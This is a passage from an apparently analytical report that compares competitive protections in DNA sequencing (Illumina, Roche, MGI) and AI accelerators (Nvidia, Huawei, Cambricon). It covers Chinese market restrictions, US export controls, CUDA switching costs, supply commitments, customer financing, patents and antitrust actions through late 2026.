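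The Axelios may be especially well suited to the short DNA fragments in blood tests for cancer, the market at issue in the Grail case. A nanopore finishes a short fragment sooner and can then start on the next, whereas an Illumina flow cell can read only a fixed number of fragments. Roche expects about 40 billion simplex reads per run from fragments of around 175 bases, but only 10 billion from fragments of around 500. At $2,400 per run, reads of the shorter fragments would cost 6 cents per million. Simplex reads have not yet been shown to be accurate enough for such tests.

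Roche also owns Foundation Medicine, a maker of cancer tests, which could become a large customer for the Axelios without Roche having to win it from Illumina. Google's position in AI chips is similar, since it can use its own TPUs whether or not anyone else buys them. But owning Foundation Medicine may put off other test developers, who would depend on a competitor for an essential supply, as Grail's rivals would have after the merger. Horsman suggested that Illumina could present itself to them as the neutral supplier.

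### Orders and installations by late 2026

Roche said at the launch that it had taken pre-orders and begun commercial shipments, focusing first on countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and France. On 30 September CNAG (2026), Spain's national centre for genomic analysis, announced that it had installed the country's first Axelios in Barcelona. Roche does not appear to have published a running total of orders or installations, so it is unclear whether it is on course for 100 machines.

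Illumina's third-quarter results are the first to cover a full quarter after the launch, but they provide little evidence of how well Roche has done, because a laboratory that bought an Axelios over the summer would probably still have been testing it.

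## China's own suppliers in sequencing and in AI chips

Roche and the American startups have to win Illumina's customers one at a time, but MGI, the sequencer maker affiliated with BGI, had help from the Chinese government, which banned imports of Illumina's machines in 2025. The United States has made it harder for American laboratories to buy from MGI. The two governments have also divided the market for AI chips. The United States has limited what Nvidia can sell to China since 2022, and China now limits what its companies can buy from Nvidia.

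### Illumina's shrinking business in China

Illumina earned about $300 million in China in 2024, or 7% of its revenue, according to Fierce Biotech's *Illumina sales flat in Q3 amid China headwinds*. Its sales there had been falling for some years because of competition from BGI and MGI. In February 2025, after new US tariffs, China's commerce ministry put Illumina on its list of "unreliable entities", and in March it banned imports of the company's sequencers.

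Illumina still took in $52 million in China in the third quarter of 2025, down from an average of about $75 million per quarter in 2024. The ban covered machines, so laboratories that already owned one could keep buying chemicals for it. China also let Illumina's local manufacturing partners sell its products to certain groups of customers and approved some models for local production. Beijing eased the import ban in November 2025, during a trade truce, but Illumina was still on the list in October 2026.

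China alone is too small a market to change Illumina's world position. Baker estimates the world market at $5 billion, so Illumina's earlier sales of $300 million a year in China were 6% of it. The fall to $52 million a quarter lowered Illumina's world share by a little under two percentage points, and losing China completely would lower it by about four more.

### MGI's sales at home and abroad

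MGI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.37 billion yuan (about $200 million), up 19% from a year earlier, according to the half-year report published under its Chinese name, 华大智造 (*2026年半年度报告*, 2026). MGI says in the report that it wins over 70% of China's public tenders for high-throughput sequencers, and that the listing of Illumina created an opportunity for domestic suppliers. Public tenders exclude private purchases and most of the chemicals that laboratories buy for machines they already own, so MGI's share of all sequencing revenue in China is probably lower.

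Protection at home has not yet made MGI profitable. The company lost 158 million yuan in those six months. It spent about a fifth of its revenue on research and development, or about $40 million, which was one twelfth of what Illumina spent in the same period.

MGI also has a substantial business outside China. MGI Tech (2026) counted 5,300 installations worldwide in April, though Illumina already had about 13,000 instruments in use in 2018. Overseas revenue in the first half of 2026 was 480 million yuan, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *华大智造AI加码+三大业务提速 海外高增成新引擎* (2026). That was 35% of MGI's total and 34% more than a year earlier. Revenue in China grew by about 12%, so most of MGI's growth came from outside its protected home market.

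A second digest, 中财网's *华大智造多组学高增94% 美洲收入翻倍驱动盈利拐点* (2026), reports that MGI's revenue in the Americas rose 96% to 201 million yuan. The Americas therefore accounted for about four fifths of MGI's overseas growth, and its revenue in the rest of the world outside China grew by about 9%.

### MGI in the United States

There appears to be no public figure for MGI's US sales since the ban on its machines ended. Its total for the Americas includes Latin America, where it has a Brazilian subsidiary. That total is about $58 million a year, which would be just over 1% of the world market if it all came from US sequencing customers. Some of it may not come from selling machines, because MGI's half-year report describes a shift from exporting products to licensing its technology abroad.

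That shift includes CoolMPS, one of the two chemistries in the California patent case. MGI and its American unit, Complete Genomics, gave Swiss Rockets, a Basel company that has mainly developed cancer drugs, an exclusive and perpetual licence to it in the United States, Europe, Latin America, Africa and Central Asia. According to Swiss Rockets' *CoolMPS™ 600*, Complete Genomics has been developing a sequencer for the Swiss company under contract since August 2025, and Swiss Rockets has agreed to buy Complete Genomics outright. Swiss Rockets planned to make the machine available in the second quarter of 2026 and aimed to sequence a genome for less than $100.

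MGI gained the legal right to sell CoolMPS in the United States and then passed the business to a European company. The announcement gives no political motive, but Chinese ownership has become a serious disadvantage in selling to American buyers. In March 2023 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to three BGI units. The BIOSECURE Act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and stops recipients of federal contracts and grants from spending that money on them.

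Earlier drafts of the act named BGI and MGI. The final version relies partly on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, to which BGI was added in 2022, and gives the White House budget office a year to publish a fuller list. The restrictions apply only once the government has written them into its purchasing rules. A private company can still buy an MGI sequencer with its own money, but the act affects a large part of the research market because many American laboratories depend on federal grants.

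Distrust of Chinese suppliers therefore now gives Illumina some of the protection it lost when its patents expired, and this protection has no end date.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The US began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022. The rules limited performance, so Nvidia designed weaker versions of its chips for China, and the US then banned those too. Epoch AI estimates that these versions made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal.

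| Nvidia chip | On sale in China from | What stopped or limited sales |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | US ban, October 2023 |
| H800 | Late 2022 | US ban, October 2023 |
| H20 | February 2024 | US ban, April 2025 |
| H200 | 2026 | Chinese import limits; Nvidia stopped shipping by November 2026 |

The H200 is the only chip in the table that Nvidia did not weaken for China. Its peak speed is more than six times that of the H20. The US government reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. Later that year, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200.

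From January 2026, the Commerce Department reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government could collect a 25% tariff. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that Congress was also discussing limits on Chinese companies' cloud access to the same kind of chips, and calls these signals mixed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

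By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips under Chinese import licences. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

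On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval. At $25,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. The 600,000 figure may be too high, or may include chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

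Two days later, a new American rule took effect that targets Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice the earlier controls on shipments had not clearly covered. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

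Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than in the clusters that train leading models. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is American. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

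### What Huawei and Cambricon sell

Huawei makes China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 450,000 of them in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Their total computing capacity grew faster, from about 180,000 to 530,000 H100-equivalents, because many more of the 2025 chips were the newer 910C. The 2025 capacity was still only about 5% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide that year.

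Cambricon, a specialist chip designer in Beijing, is much smaller. It sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Each has about a quarter of an H100's peak speed, compared with three quarters for the 910C.

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the market research firm IDC's count of AI accelerator shipments in China for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, an increase equal to roughly half of Nvidia's decline. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

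The result was disappointing for Cambricon. Its 5% comes to about 100,000 chips in six months, while its reported target for all of 2026 was 500,000.

Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, has said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count contradicts this for the first half of the year, though Xu may have used a later period or a different measure. Unit shares mean little here because the chips differ so much. Few H200s had arrived by July, so most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were presumably weaker models. If all of them had been H20s and all of Huawei's had been 910Cs, Huawei would have supplied more than four times Nvidia's peak computing capacity. The real ratio depends on the mix of models, which IDC's published figures do not include.

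Comparing peak capacity also overstates Huawei's position. Nvidia's H20 has fast memory, which makes it better at inference than its speed rating suggests, and Nvidia's software is more mature. Training a large model is the hardest test, and Nvidia still led there in July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has never let Nvidia sell to China. An export lawyer told the site that the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, Chinese developers were still choosing Nvidia's chips for their most demanding work whenever they could get them.

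### Limits on production

MGI can make as many sequencers as it can sell. It has factories in five Chinese cities and one in Latvia, and according to its half-year report, it keeps two or more suppliers for parts that several companies make. Huawei cannot expand in the same way, because advanced chips need manufacturing equipment and memory that few companies produce.

Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei obtained many of its processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's. It imported high-bandwidth memory too, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI suggests that the lower figure may count only chips made entirely within China. If so, most of Huawei's 2025 output depended on foreign parts that it can no longer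 easily replace.

Cambricon relies on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to make its Siyuan 590 chip. SMIC uses a process roughly equal to one that TSMC introduced in 2018. China cannot easily buy better equipment because the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict sales of chipmaking tools, as the American Action Forum notes.

Despite these limits, Beijing has held back the chips in Hong Kong. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide more computing capacity than Huawei's entire output in 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If even half of the 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong, that policy is depriving China of a lot of computing power.

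### Entry, prices and market share

In both industries, Chinese rivals entered before governments restricted the American leader's sales in China, so the restrictions gave existing companies more customers. BGI launched its first sequencer in 2015, ten years before China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers. Cambricon was founded in 2016 and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for data centres in 2019, both before American export controls on AI chips began in 2022.

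Prices show little sign of responding to competition. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 sold for about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025, a difference well within the estimates' margin of error. Cambricon's average price rose by 26% over the same period, from about 47,000 to 59,000 yuan. One reason may be that its main customer in 2024, probably ByteDance, had negotiated a discount for trying an unproven chip. Another is that the H20 ban left buyers with fewer alternatives, so Cambricon had no need to undercut Nvidia.

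Chinese buyers have paid more for computing power than buyers elsewhere. The Siyuan 590 cost $8,510 in 2025 and had about a quarter of an H100's speed, which works out to roughly $33,000 per H100-equivalent. Customers outside China paid about $26,000 for an H100 or H200. But the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time, cost about $76,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia had weakened its products to satisfy the export rules, which made it much easier for a Chinese chip to compete on price.

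Nvidia once dominated China and now has about a third of the units, a far larger shift in market share than any Illumina has experienced worldwide. The shares IDC lists give an HHI of at least 2,039, barely above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market and about a third of the 2023 figure for sequencing. But most of Nvidia's former customers in China left for reasons other than a better rival product, so China is poor evidence of how quickly customers who were free to choose would leave Nvidia.

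### Whether export controls created the rivals

*Backfire* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that US controls helped Huawei and hurt American companies, which lost over $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. This is plausible because a ban on the leading product gives a weaker rival guaranteed customers, whose purchases fund better chips. The ban also forces those customers to rewrite their software for the rival's hardware, and once they have done so, the main obstacle to switching is gone.

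Cambricon's results fit this account best. Its revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year of the H20 ban, and four of its five largest customers were new to that group. In 2024, a single buyer provided 79% of its revenue.

ITIF's evidence about Huawei comes mostly from telecoms equipment, where it puts the company's world market share at 34% in 2024, up two percentage points from 2018. Huawei was already the world's largest supplier of that equipment, so the figures show that it survived the sanctions, but they are weak evidence on whether sanctions can create a new competitor.

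Sequencing is a useful comparison with AI chips because the United States never stopped Illumina from selling ordinary sequencers to China. MGI grew anyway, and Illumina's Chinese revenue was falling before Beijing intervened. A Chinese rival can evidently emerge without American export controls, at least where it can manufacture freely and buy the technology, as BGI did by acquiring Complete Genomics.

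The events of 2026 also weaken the case that American controls now sustain Huawei. When Washington offered a much better chip, Beijing restricted imports of it. China might have done so anyway, because it has long aimed for self-reliance. But three American bans in three years had also shown Chinese buyers that their supply of Nvidia chips could end at any time, and no data can separate the two motives. The controls probably sped up the move to Chinese chips considerably, but Beijing's own policy is now strong enough to continue it.

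Supporters of the controls can reply that the controls were meant to limit China's computing power, whoever supplied it. The controls have done better by that measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may have numbered over 100,000 in 2024, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

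Export controls both help and hurt Huawei. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China increases demand for Huawei's, while limits on tools, memory and foreign manufacturing restrict how many Huawei can make. So far the ban has made Huawei a leader in China, but the limits on production have kept it small by world standards.

### Customers outside China

MGI earns a third of its revenue abroad, so it is more than a protected national supplier, although it remains far behind Illumina. Huawei has no comparable record of selling AI chips to foreign customers. It doesn't have enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. For now, the AI chip market is much closer than the sequencing market to being split into two separate markets, each with its own leader.

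The American rule of November 2026 could change that. Data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies may have to give up those customers or buy from someone other than Nvidia. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Kress replied that demand from other customers would make up for the loss.

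Huawei could not take over much of that business soon. The lower Jefferies figure is equivalent to around a million of Nvidia's current chips at about $40,000 each. Those chips are considerably faster than Huawei's 910C, and Huawei made only 800,000 chips of any kind in 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

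## Nvidia's position in AI accelerators and what protects it

Losing most of its Chinese business has barely slowed Nvidia. On 17 November it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier and about 100 times Illumina's third-quarter revenue. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93%, of Nvidia's total, while H200 sales to China made up only about 2%.

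### Results and margins

The figures below for the period up to July come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The customer split and supply commitments for October come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

| Three months to | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 81.6 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
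| Data centre revenue ($ billion) | 75.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 |
| From hyperscale customers ($ billion) | 43.1 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| From other data centre customers ($ billion) | 32.2 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Supply commitments at end of period ($ billion) | 119 | 279 | 390 |

Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% means it charges about four times what its products cost to make. A rival with the same production costs could charge half as much and still earn a 50% margin. Illumina's gross margin is lower, at 66.2%.

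High margins don't prove that customers are locked in, because any seller can charge more during a shortage. In August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028. According to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), she said that supply limited this figure and that customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth. She has since raised her forecast to 75%. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes, its revenue is better evidence of how much it can supply than of how loyal its customers are.

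Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027. That would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, but only about 4% more per week, because the quarter has an extra week. However, Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was 7% above its forecast of $108 billion.

Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72%. Rising costs are a likelier cause than early price cuts in response to rivals. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that higher costs led the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. If prices stayed the same, a 13% rise in costs would lower the margin to 71.5%.

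### Jensen Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and led it until 12 November 2026, when the company announced that he had resigned with immediate effect. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief. The board appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, and is looking for a permanent chief executive. *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026) links the departure to press reports about Huang's private life.

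Nvidia's board had been investigating Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. It has since widened the inquiry to former sales chief Jay Puri, according to *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec* (Gerut, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia told investors that its full quarterly report would be late because of weaknesses in its financial controls. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the opinion on those controls by Nvidia's auditor, PwC, no longer holds. Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (Open Magazine, 2026).

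The US Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining Nvidia's accounting. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that Nvidia's shares were down about 13% on 20 November.

It is too early to know whether Nvidia will lose customers over any of this, since the October quarter ended before Huang left. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were already winning customers from Nvidia and predicts that his departure will help them. Nvidia's chips and software have not changed, but many of its deals now run for years and depend on its finances, so doubts about its accounts could matter more than the loss of its founder.

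### CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, dates from 2007. An accelerator has thousands of small processing units, and programmers control them with kernels, short routines that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A fast kernel moves data through the chip's different kinds of memory so that the units rarely wait for it. The best way to do this varies from chip to chip. Nvidia's engineers have spent nearly two decades tuning kernels for common operations, and the company supplies these kernels free in libraries that run only on its own chips.

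Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a free framework that originated at Meta, which calls Nvidia's libraries. The same PyTorch program can in principle run on other companies' chips. Switching is harder when the program uses unusual operations or kernels written specially for speed, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. In June 2024, France's competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software.

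How well CUDA protects Nvidia depends on the size of the customer. Suppose a company plans to spend *C* on chips, a rival's chips would save it a fraction *s* of that, and moving its software costs *F*. Switching pays if

*s* × *C* > *F*.

If switching to other chips saves a company 20% of its spending (*s*) and rewriting its software costs $10 million (*F*), switching pays for any company that spends more than $50 million. Nvidia's hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion in a single quarter, and 20% of that is about $12 billion, which would pay for a lot of programming. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia much better against losing small customers than against losing large ones. A rich and determined developer can do without CUDA, as Google does when it trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

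There seems to be no public measure of how many customers stay with Nvidia because of CUDA. The usual evidence is developers' reports of difficulties with other chips, but those difficulties can come from the hardware as well as the software.

### AI-written code

AI coding tools should reduce *F*, because much of the work of leaving CUDA is rewriting and testing code. Benchmark results improved quickly. *KernelBench* (February 2025), from Stanford, tested whether models could write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. The best models wrote a correct kernel that matched or beat PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. A year later *CUDA Agent*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in the two easier sets and 92% of those in the hardest.

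But both projects wrote code for Nvidia's chips, so their success makes CUDA more useful. *CASS* (2025) is more relevant to leaving CUDA. It trained models on about 70,000 matched pieces of Nvidia and AMD code. The models translated 95% of source code correctly, and more than 85% of the results ran as fast as code written for the target chip. They translated low-level machine instructions correctly only 37.5% of the time.

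Meta's *KernelEvolve* (December 2025) went further, writing 160 basic PyTorch operations for three kinds of chip (Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's own) and passing the correctness tests on all of them. Meta said the system cut development time from weeks to hours.

But a company needs its whole system to work. If each of 160 translated operations has a 99% chance of having no faults that the tests missed, the chance that all 160 are sound is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 20%. A small numerical error can also go unnoticed until it spoils a long training run. Good testing therefore remains a large part of the cost, much as revalidating clinical tests is in sequencing.

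Current models can probably do more than the 2025 figures show, since AI coding has improved a lot. If the tools cut *F* from $10 million to $1 million in the example above, switching would pay off at $5 million of spending instead of $50 million. The biggest effect should therefore be on medium-sized customers, who until now could not justify the cost of the engineers. Nobody appears to have published the full cost of moving a large working system with and without these tools, so any estimate of how far the barrier has fallen in practice is still a guess.

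Nvidia is also strengthening its position in software by buying companies. Along with its November results, it disclosed an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models. Hugging Face's software also works on rivals' chips. Nvidia would have a reason to make the software work best on Nvidia chips, though there is no evidence yet that it plans to.

### Links between chips

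Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which exchange results after every small step. If a step takes eight milliseconds of calculation and two of communication, a chip that calculates twice as fast cuts the step from ten milliseconds to six, so training goes only 1.67 times as fast. A rival's chip can therefore match Nvidia's calculation speed and still train models more slowly in a cluster if the links between chips are slower.

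Nvidia connects its chips with NVLink, a very fast link that lets a group of them share work almost as if they were one chip. Its standard servers used to join eight chips this way, while the current Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 in a single rack. For connections between racks, Nvidia sells its own switches and cables, a business it acquired largely by buying the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020. Each new generation of chips comes with new networking equipment, such as the Spectrum-6 switches announced for Vera Rubin.

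Customers want Nvidia's networking equipment. Eberly reports in *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* that Nvidia's networking revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2025, while its chip revenue rose 56%. The equipment also makes it harder for customers to switch only some of their hardware to another supplier, because a data centre designed around Nvidia's racks can't simply swap in another company's chips.

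Networking is a weaker barrier to entry than those sales suggest, though. Google has linked thousands of its own chips for years, and several companies, including AMD, are developing a shared standard called UALink. Since 2025 Nvidia has allowed some other companies' chips to connect through NVLink. This makes NVLink slightly less exclusive, but Nvidia can still earn money from customers that buy their processors elsewhere.

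### A new chip every year

Nvidia used to launch a new generation of data centre chips about every two years. It now aims for one a year: Blackwell in 2024, the improved Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov, or about 17% of Nvidia's revenue. The first cloud companies to run it included Google, which also competes with Nvidia.

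Nvidia's fast pace hurts rivals because a chip takes several years to design. If Nvidia's performance per dollar improves by 50% each year, a rival chip designed to beat today's by 50% loses its advantage if it arrives a year late. Nvidia can also afford this pace more easily than anyone else. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8% of revenue. Illumina spends about a fifth of its much smaller revenue on research alone.

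Yearly launches also carry risks for Nvidia. A design flaw delayed Blackwell in 2024, and a longer delay would give rivals time to catch up. Frequent replacement also gives Nvidia's customers many more chances to switch suppliers than Illumina's customers have. Sequencing laboratories replace a machine every four to six years, whereas a large AI developer buys chips almost continuously and can give part of any order to another supplier.

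### Supply booked in advance

Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the first part of the increase mainly to memory. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter, so the commitments cover more than three years of production at that rate, or slightly less than two years at the growth Nvidia forecasts.

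Nvidia's supply contracts keep rivals out by reserving high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which advanced accelerators need and few companies can supply. A rival without access to both can't get its chips built, however good the design. Nvidia's large orders also persuade suppliers to expand for it first. Illumina never had a comparable hold over its rivals' suppliers.

Nvidia's supply contracts are the protection with the clearest evidence, because the contracts exist and a shortage is already limiting sales. It is less clear how much of the world's supply they cover, since Nvidia reports dollars rather than quantities, and part of the increase in their value may reflect higher memory prices. The protection is also temporary, because suppliers can build new factories and, as of July, most of the commitments were due by January 2029, with only $12 billion due after that.

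Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers would become a burden if demand fell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 because of the US ban on its H20 chip. The charge was about 1% of what it has now promised its suppliers.

### Financing the customers

Many of Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscale group are neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing. They are valuable to Nvidia because they don't design their own chips, but they often lack the credit to build data centres as fast as they want.

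Nvidia backs neoclouds financially. It signs leases that it expects to pass on to others and promises to cover some neoclouds' rent if they default. According to Fortune (2026), it also offers to guarantee payment for a minimum portion of a data centre. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data centre leases at $102 billion in November, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds.

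Nvidia's largest guarantee supports OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to back the land, power and buildings for an Ohio campus, owned by SB Energy, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. With limited exceptions, the campus will host only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia expects each generation of chips installed there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 72% gross margin, one generation would yield $108 billion to $144 billion in gross profit, enough to cover the guarantee.

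That comparison understates the danger, because the two risks are linked. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, it probably would not be buying new chips either. Kress said in August that Nvidia's risk from its investments in partners was limited and that its equipment could serve other customers if one partner's plans changed. That is true if a single customer fails, but in a general slump Nvidia would lose sales while its guarantees came due.

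The Ohio deal closes off one very large site to rivals, possibly for decades. No one can know how many of the customers Nvidia finances would otherwise have bought different chips, since some would have built less instead. Nvidia is also becoming more selective, and Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that stricter terms for neoclouds will make it depend more on hyperscalers that are designing replacements for its chips. The share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from outside the hyperscale group fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the October quarter, but such a small change over one quarter is weak evidence of that shift.

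### Patents

Nvidia owns thousands of patents, but none seems to block competitors the way the azidomethyl patents did for Illumina. Multiplying tables of numbers in parallel is an old idea, and engineers can build chips that do it in many ways. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all make accelerators, and no court appears to have stopped any of them over an Nvidia patent.

Nvidia's best-known attempt to enforce its graphics patents failed. In 2014 it accused Samsung and Qualcomm of infringing seven of them. The US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, found no violation in 2015, and Nvidia and Samsung settled the next year. Nvidia has benefited more from trading access to its patents. In 2011 Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion in a deal that let each company use the other's patents.

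Xockets, a Texas company with patents on data processing, and ParTec, a German supercomputing company, also sued Nvidia in 2024. A market leader that loses such a case can often pay and keep selling, as Illumina's dispute with Complete Genomics showed.

Copyright protects Nvidia's CUDA code but doesn't stop a rival from writing its own. In the United States, it lasts 95 years from publication for software written by a company's employees. AMD's software uses commands that closely resemble CUDA's. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* makes that approach legally safer, because it let Google reuse command names from the Java language. CUDA's licence forbids developers to decompile its output in order to run it on other chips, but it doesn't forbid translating their own source code.

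Nvidia's August commentary lists competition, reliance on outside manufacturers and changes in industry standards among the company's risks, but not patent expiry. A standard risk list is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the other evidence. Because no core patent protects Nvidia's position, there is no set date when its market will open to competitors. The closest parallel in sequencing is therefore Illumina after its cap patents ended.

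### Antitrust

Competition authorities have looked at Nvidia for several years without forcing it to change how it sells AI chips. A dominant position is legal in the United States and the European Union, so an authority has to prove that a company used unlawful means to gain or keep it.

The US Justice Department took responsibility for examining Nvidia in 2024. The press reported complaints that the company penalised buyers who also used rivals' chips. In September, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia denied receiving one and said that it "wins on merit". No lawsuit appears to have followed.

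French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. Reuters reported in summer 2024 that they were preparing charges, but none seem to have become public. In late 2024 the European Commission asked companies whether Nvidia tied sales of its processors to its networking equipment. Nvidia replied that its customers could choose whatever suited them and that it supported open standards. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case.

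That December the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli maker of software for sharing chips among users. It concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data centre graphics processors but that customers had alternatives to Run:ai. Nvidia still went to court to challenge the Commission's right to review such a small deal, relying on the judgment Illumina had won in the Grail case that September.

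China has taken antitrust action against Nvidia further than any other country. In September 2025, its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox. China had approved that deal in 2020 on conditions that included continued supply to Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls have since made full supply illegal, so Nvidia may have been unable to obey both governments. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but China does not appear to have said publicly that it has closed this one.

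Authorities have had more effect on Nvidia's acquisitions. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs are used across the industry, for $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken Nvidia's competitors, an argument similar to the one it made about Illumina and Grail. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, but it abandoned the deal in February 2022 after British and European authorities also raised objections.

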